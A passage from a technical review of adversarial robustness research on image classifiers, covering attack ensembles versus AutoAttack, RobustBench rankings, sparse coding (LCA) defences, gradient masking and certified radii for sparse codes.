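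The rules of the procedure also affect these totals. For example, the run for the fifth most likely class can't receive more queries than the run for the fourth, so the procedure can't go straight to a more useful target. ALMA has no random restarts, so targeted runs were the only way to give it more queries, and these runs received 2,000 of the 4,700 targeted queries under ℓ2. But PDGD, which has restarts, received another 2,500 for its targeted runs. The allocation is also an average over 17 models, and a targeted run that adds little on average may still be the one that works on a particular defence.

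### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared their 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The standard perturbation budgets for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. On ImageNet, they are 40, 3 and 4/255, respectively.

| Norm | Models where the ensemble's index is at least as high | Models where its robust accuracy is at least as low | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
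|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles did best under ℓ2. Even the 4,000-query version reduced robust accuracy as much as AutoAttack or more on all 13 models, and on one ImageNet model the 12,000-query version reduced it to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger and used fewer queries, at most 6,691 per image on average. However, those queries give only one point on the robustness curve.

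Scionis and colleagues calculated AutoAttack's index by running it at ten values of ε per model and joining the results with straight lines. Under ℓ∞, the average index was 99.57% for the ensemble and about 99.2% for AutoAttack. Some of this difference could come from the interpolation.

The ℓ2 result also depends on which models Scionis and colleagues tested. Of the 13 held-out models, 12 were adversarially trained under ℓ∞ and one under ℓ0. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained under ℓ2, all of which they had used to build the ensembles, AutoAttack and the 12,000-query ensemble differ by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack therefore overestimates ℓ2 robustness mainly on models trained for a different norm.

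The average index on the 13 held-out models stayed within 0.4 points of the average on the other 17, which suggests that the allocations carry over to new models. But nine of the 13 come from the same paper or software library as one of the 17. A defence based on a new idea would be a harder test, especially if it masks gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square Attack, which doesn't use them.

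Scionis and colleagues also ran the attacks with default settings, except for one change to PDPGD under ℓ0. Since Mura and colleagues lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points on average with a modified and tuned FMN, better settings might lower the frontier further.

### How RobustBench ranks models, and how the order changes

RobustBench measures robustness with AutoAttack. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described it as ranking models by robust accuracy at a fixed ε, under ℓ2 or ℓ∞. According to its software page as of May 2026, the benchmark also covers common image corruptions and restricts the defences it admits, because a reliable test generally requires adaptive attacks. According to *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, researchers can submit results from their own adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. There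 is no ℓ0 or ℓ1 leaderboard, so a model can rank highly without being tested against sparse changes.

Scionis and colleagues found that model rankings changed with ε on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR-10. When they ranked the ten ImageNet models with AutoAttack at different values of ε under ℓ∞, every model moved by at least two places. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, for example, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 70.3% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 58.9% for a model trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At larger values of ε, the second model had higher robust accuracy.

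Scionis and colleagues propose a defense optimality index, which ranks models without requiring a choice of ε. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the group required, and these distances form a defense frontier. A model's index is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under this frontier. The area under a full robustness curve equals the average distance, counting images the model gets wrong without an attack as 0, so the index ranks models by average distance and has the same weakness. Of the earlier made-up classifiers, the one with distances of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 has an index of 0.875, and the one with distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has an index of 0.625.

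The models' ranking also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest index under ℓ∞ (87.7%) ranks 13th of 20 under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks first under ℓ1 and third under both ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞.

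## A targeted attack on a sparse coding network

Most of the models in these comparisons get their robustness from adversarial training, but a network's design might also make it harder to attack. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) replaced the first layer of a small classifier with a sparse coding network, whose units inhibit one another. With this layer, their targeted attack usually had to change an image more before it succeeded. The difference could come from the network or from the attack, and the attack's step size, stopping rule and penalty weight are all relevant to deciding which.

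### The sparse code and the network that computes it

Sparse coding represents an image as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary. If x is the image, φ_k is pattern k and a_k is its strength, the code is the set of strengths that minimises the energy

E(a) = ½‖x − Σ_k a_k φ_k‖₂² + λ Σ_k |a_k|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Paiton derives this energy from a probability model in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm* (2019). If images are sums of patterns plus Gaussian noise, and the strengths of the patterns follow a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, the code with the lowest energy is the most probable.

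The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and co-authors proposed in 2008, finds this code with a recurrent network. Each pattern has its own unit, with an internal state u_k and an output a_k:

τ·du_k/dt = b_k − Σ_{n≠k} G_kn·a_n − u_k, where a_k = max(u_k − λ, 0)

Here b_k = φ_k·x measures how well the image matches the pattern, G_kn = φ_k·φ_n measures how much two patterns overlap, and τ sets how fast the states change. A unit outputs zero until its state exceeds λ. Once active, it inhibits every other unit whose pattern overlaps its own, in proportion to the overlap and to its own output.

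These dynamics follow from the energy. If every pattern has length 1 and no strength is negative, the downhill slope of E for an active unit is b_k − Σ_{n≠k} G_kn·a_n − a_k − λ. Substituting u_k for a_k + λ gives the right-hand side of the equation above, so the network comes to rest at the minimum of E.

In a small example, images have two pixels and the dictionary has two patterns, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. With a threshold of λ = 0.1, the image (0.5, 0.4) matches them by 0.5 and 0.62. If each unit only subtracted the threshold, the outputs would be 0.40 and 0.52. The LCA instead settles at 0.14 and 0.44, because the second pattern accounts for most of what the first one matched.

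Paiton and colleagues first trained the dictionary on unlabeled images, changing the patterns to reduce the energy. They then trained a classifier of one or two layers on the code a, using labels and cross-entropy.

### Gradients through the inference steps

A targeted attack needs the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels, and the LCA's recurrent calculation lies in between. A computer runs the LCA as a series of updates

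u ← u + h·(b − (G − I)a − u)

where h is the time step divided by τ. Each update uses only multiplication, addition and a threshold. An attacker can therefore treat T updates as T layers with shared weights and apply the chain rule through all of them. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Adversarial Attacks On Deep Unfolded Networks For Sparse Coding*, study attacks on networks that unfold a sparse coding algorithm into layers in this way.

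Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the states u with respect to the pixels, Φ the matrix whose columns are the patterns, and D a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each silent one. J starts at zero, and each update changes it to

J ← (1 − h)J + h·(Φᵀ − (G − I)DJ)

After the last update, DJ is the derivative of the code. Backpropagation multiplies the same factors in the opposite order, starting from the loss, and this takes less computation.

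The number of updates affects the direction of the gradient. With h = 0.1 in the two-pixel example, the gradient of a₁ points along (1, −0.22) after ten updates, (1, −0.74) after 100, and (1, −0.75) at convergence. An attacker who differentiates through only ten updates therefore gets the wrong gradient for a network that runs to convergence, although it is correct for a network that also stops after ten.

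Once the code has converged, the derivative of the active patterns' strengths with respect to the input can be computed directly as (Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹Φ_Aᵀ, where Φ_A contains only the active patterns. Inactive units have a derivative of zero, so the gradient doesn't show which patterns a slightly larger change to the input would activate.

### Surfaces of equal response

Paiton and colleagues predict the direction of an attack from the set of inputs that give a unit the same output, which they call its iso-response surface. Suppose an input moves within this surface along a path γ(t). The unit's output f(γ(t)) stays constant, so its derivative is zero:

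∇f(γ(t))·γ′(t) = 0

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the surface, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the surface at a right angle.

An ordinary unit applies a function to φ_k·x. Changes at right angles to φ_k don't affect its output, so its surfaces of equal output are flat. An attack that raises the output moves the image parallel to φ_k, whatever the image contains.

Inhibition between units bends the surfaces of constant activation. In the two-pixel example, a₁ = x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.0625 while both units are active, and a₁ = x₁ − 0.1 once x₂ falls to 0.05 and the second unit becomes inactive. Starting from (0.5, 0.4), an attack that raises a₁ first moves along (1, −0.75), which removes the competing pattern from the image. When x₂ reaches 0.05, the attack starts moving along φ₁ instead. The same attack on an ordinary unit would leave x₂ at 0.4.

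Paiton and colleagues tested how common such bends are in LCA networks trained on patches of natural images. The networks had 2, 4 or 10 times as many units as pixels. For each of 100 units per network, they measured the output at 900 points on each of 600 planes containing the unit's pattern. Half the planes also contained another unit's pattern, and half contained a random direction. In nearly all the planes relevant to the data, the surfaces bent away from the origin, and they bent more in networks with more units. However, the researchers measured the response in one quadrant and mirrored it into the quadrant below. In the two-pixel example, the surface bends only on the side of the competing pattern, but mirroring would show a bend on both sides.

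An attack on a classifier does more than raise one unit's output. Paiton and colleagues reply that to raise a unit's output, the attack must move partly along that unit's gradient, and that almost all such directions lead towards the unit's pattern. The second claim is too strong for the two-pixel example, where moving along (1, 1) raises a₁ but takes the image further from the line through φ₁. From the image (0.5, 0.4), 70% of the directions that raise a₁ lead closer to that line, compared with 50% for an ordinary unit.

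The argument also concerns only the direction of the perturbation, and Paiton and colleagues concede that it does not directly address the size. In the example, inhibition can decrease or increase the ℓ2 distance needed. Raising a₁ by 0.5 requires a distance of 0.40 with inhibition and 0.50 without, because the gradient is longer with inhibition. Raising a₁ to 0.9 requires 0.61 with inhibition and 0.50 without, because the inhibited unit starts from a lower output. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger in a trained classifier.

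### The experiment

Paiton and colleagues trained eight pairs of fully connected networks. In each pair, one network had an LCA first layer and the other had a first layer of leaky rectified units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones. Both networks in a pair had the same number of trainable weights. The table gives their percentage accuracy without an attack.

| Data | Layers | First-layer units | With LCA | Without LCA |
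|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 768 | 98.45 | 98.40 |
| MNIST | 2 | 1,568 | 98.76 | 98.04 |
| MNIST | 3 | 768 | 98.58 | 98.10 |
| MNIST | 3 | 1,568 | 98.60 | 98.16 |
| CIFAR-10, grayscale | 2 | 1,568 | 56 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, grayscale | 2 | 3,136 | 59 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, grayscale | 3 | 1,568 | 68 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10, grayscale | 3 | 3,136 | 69 | 70 |

The attack is the fixed-step targeted sign attack described earlier, with no limit on perturbation size. For each image, the researchers picked a wrong class at random as the target and moved each pixel by 0.005 per step, keeping its value within the valid range. The attack stopped once the network assigned the target class a probability of at least 90%, or after 500 steps.

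The formula in the paper adds the gradient of the target's loss, which would lower the network's confidence in the target. Since every network reached 90% confidence in the target, the code must have subtracted the gradient. The appendix calls the method standard gradient descent, although the formula uses only the sign of the gradient. The calculations below assume that the attack used the sign.

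An attack that stops at 90% confidence stops sooner on a network with larger logits. Paiton and colleagues therefore divided each network's logits by a temperature T before the softmax. They chose T so that the two networks in a pair had nearly the same calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the test set. For the smallest MNIST pair, T was 0.65 with LCA and 1.0 without. If a single rival class holds the remaining 10% of the probability, the target's logit must exceed the rival's by T·ln 9, which is 1.43 with LCA and 2.20 without.

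For each of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, Paiton and colleagues recorded the mean squared distance between the original and the final image. The average was higher with the LCA layer in all but one case. The advantage was smaller in three-layer networks and on CIFAR-10. They had expected both results, since a deeper classifier depends less on any single LCA unit, and one layer of patterns describes photographs less well than digits. On MNIST, the target digit was usually easier to recognise in the perturbed images from the LCA networks, as the geometric argument predicts. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had no recognisable relation to the target class. The researchers did not measure resemblance to the target class numerically.

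In earlier tests on MNIST, Paiton compared a two-layer LCA network with an ordinary one under three attacks: one targeting the most probable wrong class, one targeting the least probable class, and one with no target. Fooling the LCA network required a larger change to the input in all three, so the result does not depend on choosing targets at random.

### What a step of 0.005 implies

Over 500 steps of 0.005, a pixel can change by up to 2.5, and its full range is only 1. Any valid image can be reached within 200 steps, so the iteration limit did not put the target out of reach. Paiton and colleagues report that the attack usually finished well before the limit and that the results held for many other step sizes, although they give no figures for those.

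The attack's step size is about 1.3 of the 256 levels in a stored image. Since the attack stops at its first success, it can overshoot by up to one step. If every pixel moves the same way throughout, this inflates the mean squared distance by at most 56% for an attack that stops after five steps, 11% after 20 and 2% after 100. The attack stops sooner on the less robust network, where the percentage error is therefore larger, so overshoot lowers the ratio between the two networks' distances. For example, if the true changes are 0.10 and 0.15 per pixel, an average overshoot of half a step lowers the ratio of the squared distances from 2.25 to 2.21. Coarse steps are therefore unlikely to explain the LCA's advantage.

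A mismatch between the attack and the measure matters more. Sign steps suit the ℓ∞ norm, because they move every pixel by the same amount, but the experiment measured squared distance, which is ℓ2 in another form. For a linear classifier with gradient g over n pixels, a sign attack ends at a mean squared distance

n‖g‖₂² / ‖g‖₁²

times the smallest possible. This ratio is 1 if the gradient is equally strong at every pixel. If 100 of the 784 pixels in a digit have a gradient of 1 and the rest have 0.001, it is 7.7, because the attack moves 684 pixels by the full step for almost no effect. Two networks with the same true ℓ2 distance can thus get very different results. If inhibition concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels, sign steps will exaggerate the LCA network's robustness more than its partner's.

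On CIFAR-10, some of the measured distance comes from pixels outside the crop that the classifier receives. The attack changes the full 32 × 32 image, but the networks receive only the central 28 × 28 pixels, normalized by the full image's mean and standard deviation. The other 240 pixels affect the output only through those two numbers, but a sign attack still moves each of these pixels by 0.005 per step unless its gradient is exactly zero.

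Averaging squared distances also gives more weight to images that are hard to attack. For example, distances of 0.1 and 0.5 have a higher mean square than two distances of 0.34 (0.13 versus 0.12), but a lower mean (0.30 versus 0.34).

### The Carlini–Wagner control

An attack that directly minimises ℓ2 distance avoids the mismatch. Paiton and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the smallest MNIST pair, using Adam with a step size of 0.005 and at most 500 steps. They tried values of c between 0.5 and 1.0 and confidence values κ of 0, 0.9 and 10. As expected, this attack found smaller perturbations than the sign attack. It still needed more steps to reach 90% confidence on the LCA network, and the mean squared distance at that point was larger. This is the best evidence that the advantage is not just a by-product of sign steps, at least for that pair.

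One weakness of the control is that the researchers, unlike Carlini and Wagner, did not search for the best c on each image. Another is that the c an attack needs depends on the scale of the logits, and the calibration temperatures indicate that this scale differed between the networks.

They also measured the distance when the average confidence first reached 90%. As in the earlier A-to-B example, the distance at the first success can be much larger than the distance the attack would reach if it continued.

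Two of the three values of κ, 0 and 0.9, also do not fit a 90% threshold. The loss requires a lead of only κ, and a lead of 0.9 gives the target at most 80% confidence at T = 0.65 and 71% at T = 1. With either value, the attack could therefore pass 90% only by overshooting the required lead. Setting κ = 10 requires a lead large enough to keep confidence above 90%.

The change of variables limits how much the attack can brighten dark pixels. Adam moves the variable w by about 0.005 per step, or 2.5 in 500 steps if the gradient keeps its direction. A pixel that starts at 0.01 can then reach 0.60, but one that starts at 0.001 can reach only 0.13. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly black, which corresponds to an infinite w, so the program must first shift them slightly inside the range. The size of this shift determines how easily the attack can draw a new stroke on the background. The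 limit applies to both networks, but it may hinder the attack more on the LCA network if fooling it requires drawing part of the target digit.

### Distance to a confidence level

Both attacks measure the distance to 90% confidence, not the distance to the decision boundary, where the output class changes. Paiton and colleagues state that they did not assess how the bent surfaces affect the boundary. An LCA network could score higher than its partner even if their boundaries were equally close, if its confidence in the target rises more slowly past the boundary.

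Calibration only partly solves this. If a network's logits double, its fitted temperature doubles too, so the stopping point stays the same. But the temperature is fitted on unmodified test images, so two networks with the same calibration error on those images can still gain confidence at different rates on adversarial ones. Recording the distance when the target first became the most probable class would have given a figure comparable with those from minimum-norm attacks, without extra computation.

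The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because the LCA network was less accurate on unattacked images in all four pairs, by one to five percentage points. A network that responds weakly to changes in the image may be both less accurate and harder to push to 90% confidence, so a weak response may explain some of the LCA network's extra distance as well as its lower accuracy. This objection does not apply to MNIST, where the LCA network was slightly more accurate in every pair.

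### Checks for gradient masking

A recurrent calculation can mask gradients. Lengthy calculations did so in some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated. To guard against masking, Paiton and colleagues manually monitored the gradient values for every model and attack. This check would reveal gradients that vanish or explode, but not gradients of normal size that point in a poor direction.

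The attack's perfect success rate does not rule out poor gradients. Poor gradients make a fixed-budget attack fail, but an attack with no budget can take a roundabout route and still succeed at a larger distance. A more robust network would give the same result. Random restarts, gradient-free attacks and adversarial images from the partner network would help to distinguish poor gradients from robustness. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run every recommended check. They predict that their argument also holds for gradient-free attacks, but did not test this.

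Paiton's thesis compares the LCA with LISTA, which replaces the LCA's updates with 5, 20 or 50 trained layers that approximate the sparse code. The LISTA codes were all about equally close to those from 50 LCA updates. On 100 images, a Carlini–Wagner attack with 10,000 steps of size 0.001 needed a larger perturbation for the LCA than for any LISTA network. The attack also ended with lower average confidence in the target for the LCA (48%) than for the LISTA networks (55% or 56%).

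The attack changed the image more and achieved less against the LCA. This could mean that the LCA is more robust, or that the attack had more trouble following its gradients. An attacker could test this by running the LCA on the forward pass and using LISTA's gradient on the backward pass, as in BPDA. If this found smaller perturbations, the LCA's own gradients had helped hinder the original attack. Paiton suspects that another published defence, based on basis pursuit, may owe its robustness to masked gradients. The same suspicion applies to the LCA, because basis pursuit denoising is another way to minimise the same energy.

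### Separating inhibition from the rest of the design

The networks in each pair differ in more than inhibition. The LCA layer learned to reconstruct images without labels, while the other network's first layer learned from labels. On MNIST, only the other network's first layer was trained with dropout, which randomly switched off half its units at each step. Any of these differences could change the distance an attack finds.

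To study how selective the units are, Paiton and colleagues isolated the effect of inhibition by comparing the LCA with a linear network that had identical weights. The LCA units responded strongly to fewer natural images than the linear units did, and those images were closer to the units' patterns. However, the researchers did not report an attack on a classifier with the same dictionary and threshold but no inhibition.

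Networks with more units have more strongly bent surfaces, so if bending protects a classifier, larger dictionaries should make it more robust. Paiton and colleagues found no such improvement in their attacks. They suspect their dictionaries, which had at most four times as many units as pixels, were too small. The surfaces bend only slightly more at that size than with twice as many units as pixels, but much more with ten times as many.

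## Other tests of sparse and iterative models

Paiton and colleagues differentiated through the LCA's updates, but many other tests of sparse coding did not. Some took their gradients from a different network, and others used an approximation of the sparse stage. A sparse model's measured robustness depends heavily on how the attack computes its gradients.

### Attacks that avoid the sparse stage

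In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust*, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) tested a model with several sparse coding layers, each also receiving feedback from the layer above. A linear classifier on the top layer decided whether a photograph showed the actress Halle Berry or someone else. The researchers made adversarial examples on a convolutional network, DenseNet121, with an iterative sign attack that raised the loss for the correct label. This attack is untargeted, but with only two classes it is equivalent to a targeted one. They then tested the sparse model and four other convolutional networks on the same images.

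On 150 test images, DenseNet121's accuracy fell to zero and the other convolutional networks became much less accurate, while the sparse model's accuracy hardly changed. However, adversarial examples transfer best between similar networks. All five convolutional networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, whereas the sparse model learned by reconstructing faces and written names. The sparse model may have resisted the attack only because it has little in common with DenseNet121.

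Springer and colleagues also measured how much the images changed activity in each network's last hidden layer, relative to the units' normal variation. In the sparse model, the change was 0.05 for adversarial images and 0.04 for random noise of similar size. But the change in Inception-v3 was only 0.08, and that network still lost much of its accuracy. The researchers suggest that feedback makes it hard for a small change to push the sparse model into a wrong state. Their attack did not search for such a change, so the suggestion is untested.

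Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, put a sparse encoder in front of an image classifier. For each 4 × 4 patch of a CIFAR-10 image, the encoder computes the patch's match with each of 500 learned patterns and keeps the 50 strongest matches. It then drops each match with a probability of 95%, which leaves 2.5 on average. It replaces each remaining match with its sign, or with zero if the match is below a threshold. Unlike the LCA, it solves no optimisation problem when it encodes an image.

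A perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε can change the match with pattern d by at most ε‖d‖₁. The threshold is three times this maximum. An attacker can switch entries on and off, but turning a positive entry negative would take at least six times the maximum change.

The attack was untargeted PGD with ε = 8/255 and 20 steps of 1/255 from one starting point. It used BPDA to handle the sign function and EOT, with 40 random draws per step, to handle the random encoder. It lowered accuracy from 80.06% to 61.28%. Adversarial examples made on a separate, adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 57.76%. The strongest attack lowered it to 39.53%, using adversarial examples made on a copy of the defence whose decoder had learned to reconstruct the original image.

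The direct white-box attack was 22 points less effective than this transfer attack, a warning sign of gradient masking. The approximate gradient therefore guided the attack poorly, and the sparse defence's 39.53% accuracy may still overstate its robustness. Three adversarially trained networks kept between 42% and 46% accuracy against an attack with 50 starts of 100 steps each, while the sparse defence was tested with only one start of 20 steps, though with averaged gradients. Bakiskan and colleagues call for more research on attacks designed for new defences.

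*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a front end that can be tuned to approach the robustness of adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks while also resisting ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The comparison across norms matters because an adversarially trained network kept 43.27% accuracy against an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 but only 19.98% against an ℓ1 attack at ε = 30.

### LCA layers under attacks with full knowledge

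*LCANets* (2022) introduced convolutional networks with an LCA as their first layer. The paper claims the first attacks made with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network (Paiton and colleagues had attacked fully connected networks). Teti explains in the conference slides that earlier defences encoded and reconstructed an image before an ordinary network classified it, and that the attacks on them were made with "no or little knowledge of sparse coding layer".

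The new networks handled corrupted images well and were competitive against an attack that had no access to gradients. They were not robust to white-box PGD on UCF-101, a collection of videos of human actions. The paper concludes that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses. But adding an LCA layer to adversarially trained networks made them more robust.

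In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) compared networks with zero, one and two LCA layers. The networks classified recordings of the words "yes", "no" and "stop", and untargeted attacks changed the audio features given to the networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | LCA layers | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 86.6 | 43.9 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
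| FGSM | one | 93.9 | 26.1 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| FGSM | two | 95.0 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| PGD | none | 86.6 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD | one | 93.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | two | 95.0 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the network with one LCA layer had 2.8% accuracy, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary network. Paiton and colleagues had found that an LCA layer increased the distance their attack needed on MNIST. An LCA layer therefore doesn't make every classifier more robust. The reason for the disagreement is unclear because the two experiments differ in the data, the architecture, the norm and the use of targets.

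Dibbo and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that two LCA layers make a network more robust. From ε = 0.016 upwards, single-step FGSM lowered this network's accuracy by at least 15 points more than PGD did. At ε = 0.03, accuracy was 41.4% under FGSM and 56.7% under PGD, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 41.4%. They don't state PGD's step size or iteration count, so the attack may not have moved the inputs far enough. But PGD kept getting stronger on the ordinary network as ε grew, so if they used the same settings for both networks, this can't be the whole explanation.

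Both curves for the two-layer network are also nearly flat after ε = 0.016. Zero gradients would produce this pattern, because the attack would make no progress however large ε is. The researchers used a high sparsity penalty, λ = 1, which could set many units and their gradients to zero. Counting the recordings with a zero gradient would test this explanation.

The black-box attack, which took its gradients from an imitation of the network, adds little evidence for distinguishing robust networks from fragile ones because it was no stronger than Gaussian noise. At a setting of 0.05, the ordinary network was 86.0% accurate under the attack and 85.6% accurate under the noise.

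These tests are not independent, because Garrett Kenyon of Los Alamos National Laboratory co-authored *LCANets*, *LCANets++* and Springer's paper.

### A certificate for sparse codes

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derive a certified radius for a linear classifier that takes a sparse code as its input. Their mathematical proof doesn't depend on an attack's settings. The code φ(x) minimises the same energy as the LCA, except that strengths may be negative.

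At the minimum, a silent pattern D_i stays silent as long as its match with the reconstruction error, x − Dφ(x), is less than λ in absolute value. Its slack is therefore

λ − |D_i · (x − Dφ(x))|

and active patterns have a slack of zero. The encoder gap τ_s(x) is the (s + 1)th smallest slack. A large gap means that all but s patterns are far from becoming active.

The theorem uses three more quantities. The margin ρ is the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. The constant c_W is the largest ℓ2 distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The constant η_s measures how much the patterns overlap: for any code z with s active patterns, ‖Dz‖² lies between (1 − η_s)‖z‖² and (1 + η_s)‖z‖². If the margin and the gap are positive and η_s is below 1, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length up to

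ν = min( τ_s(x)/2, ρ·√(1 − η_s)/c_W )

changes the predicted class. The proof has three steps:

1. A perturbation of length ν moves the reconstruction Dφ(x) by at most ν, so each pattern's match with the error changes by at most 2ν. If the gap is larger than 2ν, at least all but s patterns stay silent.
2. The change in the code then involves at most s patterns, so its length is at most ν/√(1 − η_s).
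3. The difference between two logits changes by at most c_W times that length. The prediction can't change while this is less than ρ.

The bound can be cautious. Suppose the earlier dictionary of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) gains a third pattern, (0, 1), and λ stays at 0.1. For the image (0.5, 0), only the first pattern is active, with a strength of 0.4, and the slacks are 0, 0.04 and 0.1. If class A's logit is the first strength and class B's is the second, then ρ = 0.4 and c_W = √2. With s = 1, the certified radius is 0.02. With s = 2, η_s is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.05, the smaller of 0.05 and 0.126. The nearest image the classifier assigns to B is (0.4, 0.2), at a distance of 0.224, which is more than four times the larger certified radius.

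The slack is at most λ, so the certified radius is at most λ/2. Sulam and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limits the radius to 0.1 and 0.15. Their theory assumes images of length at most 1, while a digit with pixels between 0 and 1 has a length of about 9. If the experiments followed that assumption, the limits correspond to about 0.9 and 1.4 on the usual pixel scale. Carlini–Wagner attacks targeting the runner-up class changed images by an average distance of 1.50 on the ordinary MNIST network that Weng and colleagues tested. The two results come from different networks, and many images will have a certified radius well below the limit. Raising λ allows a larger radius but makes the code simpler, which can reduce accuracy.

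Sulam and colleagues compared the certificate with PGD only on synthetic data. The attack changed no labels within the certified radius, as the theorem requires, and they describe the bound as somewhat loose. On 200 MNIST images, the share of correct predictions they could certify was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, and their method does not need noise or repeated sampling.

The theorem is consistent with the failure of LCANets under PGD because it covers a linear classifier, whereas LCANets pass the code through further convolutional layers. It also gives almost no protection where the gap or the margin is small. The theorem requires the exact minimum, so an LCA that stops after a fixed number of updates has no such guarantee. Sulam and colleagues trained with 25 steps of an iterative solver, but at test time they used it only to find the active patterns and then calculated the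 patterns' strengths exactly. *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (2022) presents similar stability results for codes that switch whole groups of patterns on or off together.

### Sparse principal components

Sparsity can apply to a network's weights instead of its activity. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, reduced each image to 100 to 200 numbers before classifying it. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes each number as a weighted sum of all the pixels, with weights chosen to preserve as much variation between images as possible. The sparse version gave a non-zero weight to only about 5% of the pixels.

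If W is the matrix of these weights and a linear classifier with weights u follows, the combined classifier is linear, with gradient Wᵀu. The usual formula for a linear classifier then gives the exact distances to the boundary for a margin m:

m/‖Wᵀu‖₁ in ℓ∞ and m/‖Wᵀu‖₂ in ℓ2

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity reduces both denominators. Their argument is convincing for ℓ∞, where the denominator is an ℓ1 norm. A component of length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over all 784 pixels of a digit, and 6.2 if it is spread evenly over only 39. With the same margin, the ℓ∞ distance is 4.5 times as large for the sparser component.

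The argument doesn't work for ℓ2. In their formulation, every component has length 1 in both methods, and ordinary PCA also makes the components perpendicular. With ordinary PCA, the matrix W therefore can't lengthen any vector, which is the best possible bound for components of length 1. Sparse components needn't be perpendicular, so their bound is the same or worse. Any ℓ2 advantage of sparse components must come from larger margins or from the directions the classifier uses.

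Steunou and colleagues used a small non-linear network instead of a linear classifier in their experiments. The attacks were untargeted and had exact gradients, since a linear projection is easy to differentiate through. PGD took 40 steps of ε/4, and a version with momentum took 20 steps of ε/5. Both could cross the allowed region in that many steps. They also ran FGSM, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

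On MNIST, an ℓ∞ FGSM attack at ε = 0.1 reduced the PCA classifier's accuracy to below 80%, while the sparse classifier stayed above 95%. At ε = 0.2, the sparse classifier still had about 70% accuracy, and the PCA classifier was close to chance. The sparse classifier also did better under PGD and slightly better under Square Attack. Because Square Attack doesn't use gradients, masked gradients are a less likely explanation for the sparse classifier's advantage.

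Under ℓ2, the two classifiers performed similarly on MNIST for small perturbations. These tests also stopped at ε = 0.2, a small fraction of the distances attacks usually need on MNIST, so they cover only the start of the robustness curve. The comparison shows that sparse components are more robust than dense ones under ℓ∞, but it does not include an adversarially trained network.

### The number of inner steps

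Like the LCA, some other models run an iterative calculation for each input. A deep equilibrium model repeats one layer until its state z stops changing, so that z = f(z, x). The analysis-by-synthesis classifier that Schott and co-authors proposed in 2018 has a generative model for each class. It searches for each model's best reproduction of the input and compares the classes by how well they explain the image.

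An attack on an iterative model has two iteration counts. The outer count, K, is the number of times the attack changes the input. The inner count, T, is the number of steps the model takes to compute each output. The attacker should not change T on the forward pass, because that would change the classifier, but can choose how many inner steps to differentiate through on the backward pass.

Too few inner steps gave the wrong gradient in the two-pixel LCA example, and they can also reverse the attack. Suppose a state z follows z ← 0.9z + x until it settles at 10x, and the target's logit is z − 5x. Once z settles, the logit is 5x, so the attack should increase x. Differentiating through only the last five inner steps gives a derivative of 4.1 for z and −0.9 for the logit, so the attack decreases x. With seven steps, the logit's derivative is 0.2, which has the right sign. With 50, it is 4.9,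 close to the correct 5. More outer steps can't correct the sign, because each would move x the wrong way.

As with a converged sparse code, the derivative of a settled equilibrium state has a direct formula:

dz/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x

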